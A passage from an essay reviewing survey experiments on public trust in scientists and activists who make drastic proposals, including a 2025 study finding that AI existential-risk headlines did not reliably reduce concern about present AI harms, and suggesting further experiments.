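| Beall and colleagues | Scientist makes controversial proposal on severe weather | The scientist | +0.18 |
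| Zhang | *Nature* endorsed Biden | *Nature*, among Trump supporters | −0.63 to −0.85 |
| Zhang | *Nature* endorsed Biden | American scientists, among Trump supporters | −0.13 to −0.16 |
| Simpson and colleagues | Group wants to end all use of animals for food | That group | −1.1 |
| Simpson and colleagues | Group uses extreme methods | That group | −0.5 |
| Simpson and colleagues | Group uses extreme methods | Its moderate ally | +0.14 |

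The speaker's loss is usually much larger than any effect on others. An activist who cares only about the cause might accept that, but a scientist whose influence depends on people's trust would have more to lose.

### Headlines about the end of the world

Critics of people who warn of AI catastrophe worry that such warnings distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a comparison group read nothing.

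The catastrophic headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The drop did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

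*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even if the public worries about both dangers, governments and funders could still neglect one of them. Hoes and Gilardi also did not ask whether people trusted those who gave the warnings, and did not test headlines that proposed action. Their result is therefore somewhat reassuring about frightening forecasts, but it is little evidence of what happens when someone follows a forecast with a demand for force.

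### Wars and officials

These studies recorded the reactions of ordinary people, mostly to protest or mild advocacy. None tested reactions to a scientist who calls for war, as Russell and Yudkowsky did conditionally, and none measured trust among officials. The experiments measured reactions within minutes, and the London study over about two weeks. Zhang could not say whether the distrust he found would last.

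The lack of evidence about officials is the more serious gap for judging influence. A president choosing an adviser knows much more about the candidate than participants knew about Dr. Wilson, and may agree with the drastic opinion or need the candidate's skills. The public's reaction can still make officials afraid to choose someone, but none of the experiments tested this.

Participants also read exactly what the researchers gave them. Outside an experiment, most people learn of a proposal from a headline, which may omit its conditions. Testori (2026), in *Do Words Matter*, found that people's judgments of climate activists were associated with media framing as well as the activists' methods.

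Researchers could directly test how coercive proposals affect trust in the scientists who make them. They could show people the same article by the same physicist, changing only whether it ends with a call for a voluntary treaty, a treaty with penalties, an ultimatum or an immediate attack, and whether the headline mentions the conditions. It would be harder to show these versions to legislators and their staff, but their trust decides whether a scientist gets the job.
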